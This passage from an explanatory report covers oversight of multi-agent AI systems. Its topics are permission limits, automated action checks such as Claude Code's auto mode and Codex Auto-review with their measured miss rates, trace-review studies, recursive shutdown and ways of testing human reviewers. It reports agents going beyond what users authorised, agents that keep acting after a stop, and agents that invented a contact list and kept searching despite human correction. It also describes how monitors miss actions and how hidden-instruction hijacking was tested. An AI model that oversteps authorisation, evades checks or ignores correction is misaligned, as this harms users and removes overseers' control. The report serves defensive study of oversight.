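No list covers every case. Koch and Wellbrock describe a rule that blocks every supplier outside the company's catalogue, including one needed for a legitimate emergency purchase. If the hall floods the night before the conference, the only available replacement may not be in the catalogue. The decision should then go to the user, who can approve that one payment without changing the rule for everyone.

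There will also be harmful actions that nobody thought to forbid. Muruaga's system refuses an action when authority for it is missing or unclear, so a gap in the rules usually causes a delay rather than a loss. This makes the agents safer but sends more questions to the user.

The number of requests the conference user receives therefore depends on how often something unexpected happens. If the limits produced 20 exceptions in addition to the four approvals, the user would face 24 requests, more than the 15 they started with. Neither Muruaga nor Ibrahim and Li measured whether limits reduce the mental effort of supervising agents. Muruaga simulated the person who gave approvals, and Ibrahim and Li timed the software. Muruaga suggests setting the approval threshold so that the "approval burden" stays below 15%, but that is a target, not a finding. A company can check whether limits help its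 own users by counting the requests they receive before and after it introduces the limits, and recording how long they spend on each one.

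## Using automated checks in place of approvals

Limits on spending and recipients can't settle questions of judgment, such as whether the instruction "sort out the hotel" covers making a nonrefundable payment. A company can send such questions to the user or have a second AI model read each proposed action and allow or block it. Claude Code's auto mode is the best-documented example of this kind of check.

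### How auto mode decides

Most actions never reach the second model. A fixed rule allows tools that only read information and actions the user has specifically permitted. It also allows changes to files in the project folder, because programmers normally keep earlier versions and can restore them. Anthropic ignores any standing permission that would let the agent run almost any program, since the most dangerous commands could otherwise skip the check.

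The check examines the rest, including commands, requests to websites and the creation of subagents. A fast filter first answers yes or no without reasoning, and it is instructed to block when in doubt. Actions it allows go ahead. If it flags one, the model examines the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding. In the conference example, a rule would allow comparing halls, the filter would probably allow an email to the caterer, and a payment might get the slower examination.

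Anthropic writes most of the check's instructions, but customers can change what it treats as trusted, what it blocks and which exceptions it makes. The default has more than 20 blocking rules, which cover actions such as mass deletion and changes to shared resources that the agent didn't create. Anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

Anthropic's check receives the user's messages and the proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, because an agent can justify a bad action with a persuasive but false argument. Anthropic also withholds the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker could hide instructions. The check did worse on overreaching actions when engineers added the explanations and these contents. When they gave it only the proposed actions, it missed fewer overreaching actions but blocked things that users had plainly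 asked for.

One drawback of this design is that if the venue subagent proposes to pay invoice 4471, the check can't determine whether the invoice number came from the hall's email or the subagent made it up.

After a block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer route. A mistaken block therefore usually leads to one retry and doesn't interrupt the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode returns control to the user. If the session has no screen on which to ask the user, it ends.

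### The March 2026 tests

An automated check can block a harmless action, which wastes time, or miss a dangerous one, which may do damage. Anthropic measured both kinds of error on actions from its own employees' sessions, using 10,000 ordinary actions and 52 in which an agent had tried to help but went dangerously beyond what the user had authorised.

| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
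|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The filter alone would have stopped about 850 of the 10,000 ordinary actions. The second stage reduced that to about 40, but it also released some dangerous actions that the filter had stopped.

Even a 0.4% false-positive rate matters when dangerous actions are rare. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, then among 10,000 actions the check would block about eight of the ten dangerous ones and 40 harmless ones, so only about one block in six would be justified. Users who had to answer each block might soon start to dismiss them, which is a good reason to let the agent try another route before asking the user.

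The 17% miss rate is much less certain than the 0.4% rate of wrongly blocked actions, because it is based on about nine misses among only 52 actions. Its 95% confidence interval is roughly 9% to 30%, compared with about 0.3% to 0.5% for wrongly blocked actions.

The 52 actions also came from sessions where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so the set contains no overreaching action that everyone overlooked. Anthropic's engineers used the same set to tune the filter and choose what the check would read, which could make the result look better than it would on new cases.

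In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user might have asked the agent to tidy up a set of code changes without agreeing that it could overwrite the project's history. Anthropic considers auto mode a clear improvement for people who would otherwise skip all approvals, but "arguably a regression" for those who review every action carefully.

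### Real sessions with and without auto mode

Anthropic's comparison of flagged real sessions also favoured auto mode. Serious harm that the user had not requested occurred in 2.4% of the auto mode sessions and 6.3% of the manually approved ones. Harm counted as serious from 7 on the scale of 0 to 10, the level of deleting rows from a live database. The grading model separately rated how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Anthropic found a gap at every severity level it tested.

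Auto mode may have caused this difference, but the comparison can't show that it did. Users chose their own mode, and the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not all sessions. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, 63 of them with a serious incident. If the safety systems flagged all of those incidents, as part of 1,000 flagged manual sessions and 2,625 flagged auto mode sessions, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though auto mode had prevented nothing. A different pattern of flagging could also hide a real benefit.

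The count may also leave out harm that the check let through. The model that did the grading had to judge whether the user had asked for an action, which is the judgment auto mode most often got wrong in March, so the grader and the check may make the same mistakes.

Two outside firms tested auto mode against deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real programming work. The check missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, made 720 attempts to hijack each of three Claude models with hidden instructions, and none succeeded in auto mode. But Anthropic reports that only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against its latest models with no permission checks, so most of this resistance comes from the models rather than from auto mode.

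### What other vendors offer, and what is on by default

OpenAI's programming agent Codex works in a sandbox, a closed-off area where it can read files and run commands without asking. An action that crosses the boundary, such as contacting a website, needs approval. With the Auto-review setting, a separate AI agent, rather than the user, approves or rejects these actions.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with figures from OpenAI's own use. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, and each of the other 720 would have interrupted a user. The automated reviewer approved 713 of these and refused seven. In four of those seven, the agent found a safer way to continue, so only three reached a person. In a separate test on artificial cases of overreaching, the reviewer missed 9.7%. This doesn't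 show that it is better than Anthropic's check, which missed 17%, because Anthropic's cases came from real sessions.

The two companies disagree about what information the automated reviewer should see. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, part of the Codex manual, the reviewer normally gets the results of earlier actions and the agent's visible updates, but not its hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also look up information. It interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews.

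The defaults also differ. In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, unless the customer had already chosen otherwise. By 12 November it was the default for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Programs built with Anthropic's developer kit still started with manual approval, so a company that used the kit to build a conference orchestrator would have to turn on auto mode. Codex sends approval requests to the user by default. Sina Finance (2026) reported in October that the head of Codex had made Auto-review free for everyone who signs in with a ChatGPT account, but users had to enable it in the settings.

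Automated checks are also spreading beyond programming. Anthropic announced in October that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on the same three plans. OpenAI's "dots" are agents that run continuously and work across a user's apps. *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how they combine rules written by the user with a separate check before they act.

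### When the user hasn't stated the limits

The first independent test of auto mode found a far higher miss rate than Anthropic's own test. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 128 requests for four kinds of computer maintenance, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. Each request made the goal clear but left open which items the agent could touch or how much was at risk. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the unauthorised actions (95% range: 73.8% to 87.4%).

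| | Anthropic's test | Ji and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|
| Where the actions came from | Real sessions at Anthropic | 128 deliberately ambiguous requests |
| What counted as a miss | The check allowed a dangerous action that a person had refused or flagged | A change outside the permitted scope went ahead, even if the check never examined it |
| Miss rate | 17% | 81.0% |

More than a third of the changes (36.8%) were of a kind that auto mode allows by rule. Among the 160 actions the check did examine, it missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their result and Anthropic's to the different workload and don't see a contradiction. Their 81% does not estimate how often auto mode fails in everyday use. Anthropic had already warned in its launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, that the check might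 allow risky actions when the user's intent was ambiguous.

In a November retest, reported in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (2026), Yang, Zhou and colleagues ran the same 128 tasks on Claude Code, Codex and the Chinese product Qwen Code. They counted an action as unauthorised if it affected any item outside the set that the answer key permitted. The checks missed 54% of such actions on Claude Code, 93% on Codex and 80% on Qwen Code.

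But 132 of the 143 unauthorised actions broke rules that appeared in neither the user's request nor the information the agent had found. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old files from certain experiments. Under the answer key, the agent could delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't mention that restriction. A stranger approving actions on the user's behalf couldn't have known about it either, though the user might have.

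Yang and colleagues then added the missing rules to the requests and had each product judge the same actions again.

| Product | Missed, original request | Missed, rules stated | Authorised actions blocked, original request | Authorised actions blocked, rules stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

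Both kinds of error fell. When the agents repeated all the tasks with the rules stated, none of them proposed an unauthorised action in 384 attempts. Stronger checking models did not make up for missing rules. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the checker, Claude Code missed one of 24 actions, but only because the model declined to answer, which Claude Code treats as a block. It also blocked 134 of 224 authorised actions in another set, up from 23.

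The retest also helps with the disagreement about what a check should read. Across ten model settings, adding the results of earlier actions didn't reduce the average miss rate when the rules were missing (58% without the results, 62% with them), but it cut misses from 9% to 2% when the rules were included. Information about who owns a file helps a check only if its rules also state whose files the agent may delete.

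These results are for ideal instructions, since the added rules came from the answer key and were complete. Real users forget things, and if the conference user never mentions the two wheelchairs, a check that compares the booking with the request won't block a hall for having stairs.

### Whether this is still human control

Under Baum and Laux's test, the user is not in the loop for an individual action, because it can go ahead without any contribution from them. The user can still be on the loop by setting the rules beforehand and interrupting the work.

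An automated check can arguably count as human control, since the alternative in practice is often a tired user who accepts requests unread. The check compares each action it examines with what the user wrote. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, it stopped far more dangerous commands than the testers did, however long the session had lasted. If control means that a system responds to people's reasons, as in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition, a check that applies the user's instructions can strengthen it.

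Automated checks can be unreliable. When Yang and colleagues had Claude Code judge the same 24 unauthorised actions three times under the original requests, it missed 13, then 10, then 16. A company can discover such inconsistency by repeating a test, which it can't easily do with a tired employee.

One objection is that automated checks move authority from the user to the vendor. Anthropic writes the check's fixed instructions and chooses the model that runs it. The check is meant never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address, even at the user's request, so the user has to leave auto mode or run the command in person. In Codex, a user can approve a refused action for one more attempt, but OpenAI lets the reviewer refuse again if its policy doesn't allow users to overrule that kind of refusal. These are sensible precautions against serious mistakes, and companies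 can adjust parts of both policies, but the user still can't always make the final decision inside the automated system.

A check can also approve an action even when it rates the user's authorisation as poor. In one run with the rules stated, Codex's reviewer rated authorisation as low for 76 of 84 unauthorised actions and still approved 16 of them. For 15 of the 16, its explanation described the action as small, limited or reversible. An employee who reasoned like this would be judging an action by how much damage it might do instead of whether their manager had allowed it.

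When an automated check replaces approval, there is also no person who judged the action. If the deposit goes to the wrong hall, the record contains only a model's verdict. The vendor knew the check's error rates but nothing about the conference, and the user, who did know about the conference, never considered the payment. The check therefore cannot replace human involvement in a decision that significantly affects a colleague under data protection law.

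This objection isn't decisive for most other actions, because users who must constantly approve actions often exercise no real judgment either, even if the record suggests they did. It matters more whether somebody chose the check knowingly. A manager who has read the error rates, written down the company's rules and accepted responsibility for the remaining mistakes can meet the tracing condition without approving each action. An employee whose software switched to auto mode by default may not know that there is a check, let alone what it misses.

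A check therefore preserves control over the limits that people have stated, but has to infer the rest. In the invented conference, a rule could allow the 240 actions that only read information. The check could review 56 more, made up of the 45 reversible actions and the 11 irreversible ones within the company's limits. If it wrongly blocked 37% of them, as Claude Code's check did with authorised actions in the first runs of the retest, it would block about 21 and hand control back to the user. At 2%, the rate with the rules stated, it would block about one, so clear instructions would reduce interruptions as well as mistakes.

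That leaves the four actions outside the limits, including the €3,000 deposit on the hall. If one such payment in 100 is wrong, the expected loss is €30. A careful five-minute review costs €5 and catches 90% of mistakes. The table shows what this review would add after an automated check, assuming the user also catches 90% of the mistakes the check has missed.

| Miss rate of the check | Expected loss after the check | Saved by the user's review | Worth €5? |
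|---|---|---|---|
| 9% (low end of Anthropic's range) | €2.70 | €2.43 | No |
| 17% (Anthropic's result) | €5.10 | €4.59 | Just short |
| 30% (high end of the range) | €9.00 | €8.10 | Yes |
| 54% (Claude Code in the retest, rules unstated) | €16.20 | €14.58 | Yes |

Anthropic's sample is so small that its uncertainty could change the answer. All four rates also come from computer work, and nobody knows how often such a check would miss a bad contract for a hall. Until the company has its own records, the user should keep that approval.

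## Following, stopping and testing the work

With authority limits and automated checks in place, the agents carry out 296 of the 300 actions in the invented conference without asking the user. The user is still responsible for the result, so they must be able to see how the work is going, interrupt it, undo what went wrong and judge the finished conference. Without approval requests to draw attention to decisions, the user has to notice problems alone, often in a long record of work by seven agents.

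### Goals first, steps on request

OrchVis, Zhou's proposed display for the work of several agents, separates goals from tasks. A goal is a state the user wants, such as having a confirmed ticket from Atlanta to San Francisco for under $400. A task is a procedure that might achieve it, such as searching for flights, applying a coupon and checking out. Zhou argues that people look at results first and examine the steps only when a result seems wrong, so OrchVis hides the steps until the user opens them.

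The orchestrator first turns the user's request into a tree of goals. The user sees the top level, such as flight, hotel and itinerary, and can open each goal to read and edit the ones beneath it before work starts. The system gives each goal a condition that software can check. It then assigns the goals to subagents according to their tools and past performance.

As results come in, a verifier compares them with the conditions. Some are hard constraints, which the result must meet, and others are soft constraints, which are preferences. The verifier reports whether each goal has been achieved and also calculates a score, in which λ is the weight given to preferences:

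S = (hard constraints met ÷ all hard constraints) + λ × (soft constraints met ÷ all soft constraints)

An option that fails a hard constraint can score higher than one that meets them all. Suppose the conference hall has four hard constraints (date, price, room for 40 and step-free access) and two soft ones (daylight and a nearby station), and λ is 0.5. A hall without step-free access that meets everything else scores 0.75 + 0.5 = 1.25. A hall that meets all four hard constraints but has neither daylight nor a station nearby scores 1. The display should therefore show the yes-or-no result before the score.

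If two goals conflict, as when a flight lands too late for an evening show, OrchVis marks them and opens a panel. The upper layer shows the goals, and the lower layer shows the subagents' tasks and tool calls. The user can compare suggested repairs by predicted progress, risk and cost. OrchVis pauses only the affected branches. If a train arrived after the conference's first talk, the travel and programme subagents would wait for the user while the catering subagent carried on.

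Zhou reports no evaluation of OrchVis and leaves benchmarks and user studies to future work, so there is no evidence yet that it helps people find errors. The verifier checks only the conditions in the tree. If the orchestrator leaves wheelchair access out of the goals, a hall with stairs will appear as a completed goal unless the user notices the omission when reading the tree at the start.

### Small errors in long traces

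A trace is the record of an agent's steps shown to the person who reviews its work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people find errors using a trace. Each study had 12 participants and used Magentic-UI, the Microsoft prototype in which users edit the agent's plan. All the participants worked for a large technology company and had some experience with agents, so they were probably better prepared than most users.

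In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes, and comparing annual aquarium passes with day tickets for a family. (Mozannar and colleagues' earlier paper describes similar tasks, so the two may share sessions.) Of the 31 attempts that finished, 16 ended in a wrong result. The participants had missed errors that were small but changed the answer:

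- In one pizza order, the trace reported that the agent had added three items to the cart. The participant read this and believed it, but the cart contained only two.
- In six of the 12 aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got to the correct answer.
- The agent assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the ticket price. Only two participants noticed, one of them because they happened to be watching at that moment.

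Participants who noticed a problem didn't always act on it either. One saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway.

The second study compared three kinds of summary. Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, judged whether finished answers were correct. They could also open the full trace.

| Summary | What it shows | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Average time per answer |
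|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main steps in order | 39% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | A written explanation with links to screenshots | 52% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | A checklist of requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions | 65% | 525 seconds |

Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. The participants' explanations are more informative. Those who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable, and a flowchart draws attention to the process. But participants also used the process to find mistakes, and some felt lost when the specification separated the requirements from the process.

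Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues therefore combined the two in a new interface for the third study. The interface marks each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, lists the agent's assumptions, and links every entry to the relevant passage and screenshot in the trace. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with the ordinary trace and four with the new interface. Half of the answers were wrong.

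| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 73% (35 of 48) | 77% (37 of 48) |
| Wrong answers found | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time to find a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Counts calculated from the published averages imply that the new interface didn't help participants find any more errors. The slight gain in accuracy came from two correct answers that participants accepted with the new interface but rejected with the ordinary trace.

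The confidence ratings are more worrying. With the ordinary trace, people were less sure when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, so their doubt was a useful warning. With the new interface, they were about equally sure in both cases.

The numbers are small, so the difference in time could be due to chance, and the rise in confidence after a missed error is barely statistically significant. Participants could also use a browser to do the task themselves, which may have narrowed the gap between the two displays. The researchers filled in the checklist by hand from the agent's account in the trace, so participants saw a green tick beside any requirement the agent wrongly reported as met.

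### Between the full record and the summary

A full trace contains the evidence of an error, but few people will read all of it. A summary is quick to read but can leave out the step that went wrong. An orchestrator makes both problems worse, because there are seven records to read and the summaries may summarise other summaries.

Hiding the steps until a result looks wrong, as OrchVis does, doesn't help users catch errors that leave the result looking right, such as an estimated youth price in place of a real one. Showing all the steps doesn't solve this either, since the participants in the first study had them on screen.

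The better compromise is probably a short summary that links to evidence, as long as the evidence doesn't come only from the agent. Zhu and Cai argue that verification should compare the observed state of the world with the goal, rather than ask the same model whether it succeeded. Checking the cart would have revealed the missing item in the pizza order. For the conference, "hotel booked" could link to the hotel's confirmation, and "step-free access" to the hall's floor plan.

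The summary should also list what the agents assumed and what they couldn't find. An entry such as "Assumed that every guest stays one night" lets the user correct the assumption if it's wrong. An entry such as "Found no information about accessible toilets" is more useful than leaving the subject out, because readers rarely notice omissions. Asking the user about every assumption would bring back constant interruptions, but the agents can record them.

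Software can't judge the whole result, because people's standards differ and change. One participant knew the agent had found only five of six tuna recipes and thought that was good enough. Others changed the goal after seeing the options. Someone planning a conference might likewise read the draft programme and decide that the day needs a longer lunch.

Models' visible reasoning is also becoming a weaker basis for oversight. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a UK AI Security Institute report, that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than expected.

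### From approving to interrupting

Users who stop approving actions may still be supervising. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared new and experienced users of Claude Code. A "turn" here is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
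| Turns interrupted by the user | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action beforehand and so have less reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something needs correcting. On this reading, experienced users still oversee the agent, but in a different way.

The figures fit this explanation, but there are other possible explanations. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more intervention. The product's default settings at the time also pushed new users towards approvals. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the study came out in February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have supervised differently from the start.

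An interruption also doesn't always mean that the user caught an error. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical information or corrections in 32%. They interrupted another 17% of the time because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because they had received enough help to continue alone. Anthropic didn't measure how many errors users should have interrupted but missed, so the study doesn't show what share of errors users catch.

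The agents' own questions provide another kind of oversight. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. The most common reason for stopping (35%) was to offer a choice between approaches. But Anthropic doesn't know whether the agent stopped at the right moments.

Anthropic concludes that rules requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer, and that regulators should ask whether people can monitor and intervene effectively. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion. Its data support the claim that experienced users move away from approvals, but don't show that interrupting the agent protects them as well as approving its actions would. The study also describes use before August, when Anthropic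 made auto mode the default. Many new users no longer begin by approving actions, so they may not learn when to interrupt in the same way.

Programming suits this kind of supervision because people can test code before releasing it. Anthropic expects the shift to be slower, or to look different, in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. A conference user who reads a progress report every afternoon can still cancel a hotel room that has a 48-hour free cancellation period, but can't stop a payment that went out that morning, so interruption is better suited to the 45 reversible actions.

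### A stop that reaches every agent

Suppose the company cancels the conference and the user stops the orchestrator. The hotel subagent is a separate process with its own instructions and access to the booking site. If it receives no stop command, it may reserve 40 rooms an hour later. The user won't expect this because the orchestrator's window shows that work has ended.

Reid and colleagues call for "recursive shutdown", in which an orchestrator that is shutting down signals its subagents to do the same, and each subagent has to pass the signal to any agents it created. An orchestrator that has crashed can't send the signal, so they also recommend time limits, after which an abandoned agent shuts down by itself.

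If each of the six subagents acts once every 100 seconds, a ten-minute limit allows up to 36 more actions after the orchestrator has gone, and a one-hour limit allows up to 216. A very short limit would interrupt legitimate work, so subagents could instead renew their permission to run every few minutes, as long as the orchestrator is active and nobody has ordered a stop.

A company could build the stop in four steps:

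1. The gateway between the agents and their tools refuses all new actions for the conference, including the creation of subagents.
2. Software outside the orchestrator sends a stop signal to every agent on its own list.
3. Each agent's harness confirms that the agent has stopped, and the user sees which confirmations are missing.
4. The user receives a list of unfinished business, such as payments in progress and bookings about to become binding.

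The first step works even if the signal fails, for the same reason that withdrawing a permission works only if the software checks it at every action. The last step is necessary because an abrupt stop can do damage. If the travel subagent has cancelled the old train tickets but not yet bought new ones, stopping it leaves 40 people without a seat. If the user has only changed their mind, the agent could finish or reverse its current step before stopping, but an immediate stop is safer if someone may have hijacked the agent.

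Telling agents that they are wrong may not stop them. Reid and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which four AI agents were organising an event. One agent invented a list of 93 contacts and asked another to look it up. The second agent created an empty file with a suitable name, and the agents then treated the file as proof that the list existed. They spent four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. Each agent had wasted more than eight hours before a person stepped in to end the search. Reid and colleagues suggest recording who created each shared file and on what evidence, which would have made the empty file easier to recognise.

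The person in charge also needs controls other than a stop button. Reid and colleagues list the ability to pause a workflow, withdraw access to tools, reverse staged actions (those prepared but not yet carried out) and return to manual work. Undoing one action often means undoing others. If the user moves the conference to another date, the hotel rooms, trains, catering and invitations have to change too, and each may have a different cancellation deadline. A useful undo function would show these connections before the user confirms.

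Zhu and Cai warn that having a takeover button does not prove that control is effective. To test its button, a company can do a trial run with fake payments, stop the orchestrator at a random moment and count the actions that still go through.

### Testing the people who review

A company also has to find out whether its reviewers catch mistakes. Reid and colleagues recommend several measures that together make a test procedure.

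First, the company caps how many reviews one person handles in a given period, with separate caps for different levels of risk. Suppose a colleague in finance reviews four payments for each of 30 conferences a month. At five minutes each, these 120 reviews take ten hours. If the requests exceed the cap, the system should slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in another reviewer.

The company then records how long each decision takes, how long requests wait, and how often reviewers refuse or escalate. These figures can reveal changes, such as a reviewer's decision time falling from four minutes to 20 seconds, but not whether the decisions were right.

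To measure how many errors reviewers miss, the company inserts known errors among the real requests. It can invent them, reuse outputs it already knows to be bad, or replay near misses. For past cases, someone first has to work out the correct decision without time pressure. The company then compares the correct decisions with the ones reviewers make under their normal workload. The software must block every inserted error, whatever the reviewer decides, so that the test can't cause a real payment.

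If reviewers catch 5 of 20 inserted errors, the estimated detection rate is 25%, but the 95% interval runs from about 9% to 49% because the sample is so small. The company can rule out the 90% it assumed for a careful user. It can't tell whether its reviewers perform as poorly as Anthropic's paid testers, who stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands, or catch nearly half of all errors.

Without an automated check, the expected loss on the hall deposit was €30 and a careful review cost €5, so the review is worthwhile only if it catches more than about 17% of mistakes (5 ÷ 30). The interval includes rates on both sides of that threshold, so the company can't yet tell whether the review is worthwhile. If reviewers caught 25 of 100 inserted errors, the estimate would still be 25%, but the interval would shrink to about 17% to 35%, and the review would probably be worth its cost.

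Collecting enough test results takes time. If one request in 20 is a test, 20 inserted errors require 400 requests. A conference with one plan and four approvals produces five requests, so a single user would need 80 conferences. The company could combine results from many users, or hold a practice session with more frequent errors. But frequent errors may keep people alert, so a practice session probably overestimates how well they catch errors in everyday work.

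The total can also hide large differences between types of error. If the 20 errors were five wrong amounts, five wrong dates, five bad cancellation clauses and five missing requirements, reviewers might catch all five wrong amounts and nothing else. Telling them to concentrate would then probably achieve little. The company should first check whether the requests displayed the date, the clause and the agreed requirements. It should also count how many correct requests reviewers refused.

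Reid and colleagues propose another test. Reviewers take a sample of completed jobs and reconstruct what happened, why, on what evidence, and where someone could have intervened. The company measures how accurate they are, how long they take, which handoffs they miss and how confident they feel. For the conference, a reviewer might be asked to find out why the venue subagent rejected the cheaper hall. If nobody can do this from the records, the company will struggle to explain a serious mistake later.

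### Signs that control has become nominal

Control is nominal when people still have the formal power to decide but no longer influence the outcome. Most signs of nominal control also have an innocent explanation, so the company should investigate before it blames the reviewer.

| Sign | Possible cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers accept almost everything | The agents make few mistakes, or nobody reads the requests | Insert known errors to find out which |
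| Large payments get approval within seconds | Habit, or a request with nothing to examine | Show the contract, and ask for a fact from it before payment |
| Requests wait longer and longer | Too much work for one person | Enforce the cap, pause low-priority agents or add a reviewer |
| Inserted errors get through | The evidence is missing, or the reviewer is tired or lacks the expertise | Add the evidence, send fewer requests or choose another reviewer |
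| Reviewers feel as sure about missed errors as about correct approvals | They trust the ticks on a checklist | Link each tick to evidence from outside the agent's account |
| Nobody can reconstruct a finished job | The records are scattered across agents | Keep a common log, and use a standard readable form for every handoff |
| Reviewers can refuse a request but can't stop the work | The company gave them too little authority | Let them pause agents, withdraw access and reverse staged actions |
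| Agents keep acting after a stop | The signal doesn't reach every subagent | Block actions at the gateway, pass the signal down and set time limits |
| Reviewers no longer make such decisions themselves | They are losing practice | Reserve some decisions for people to make from scratch |
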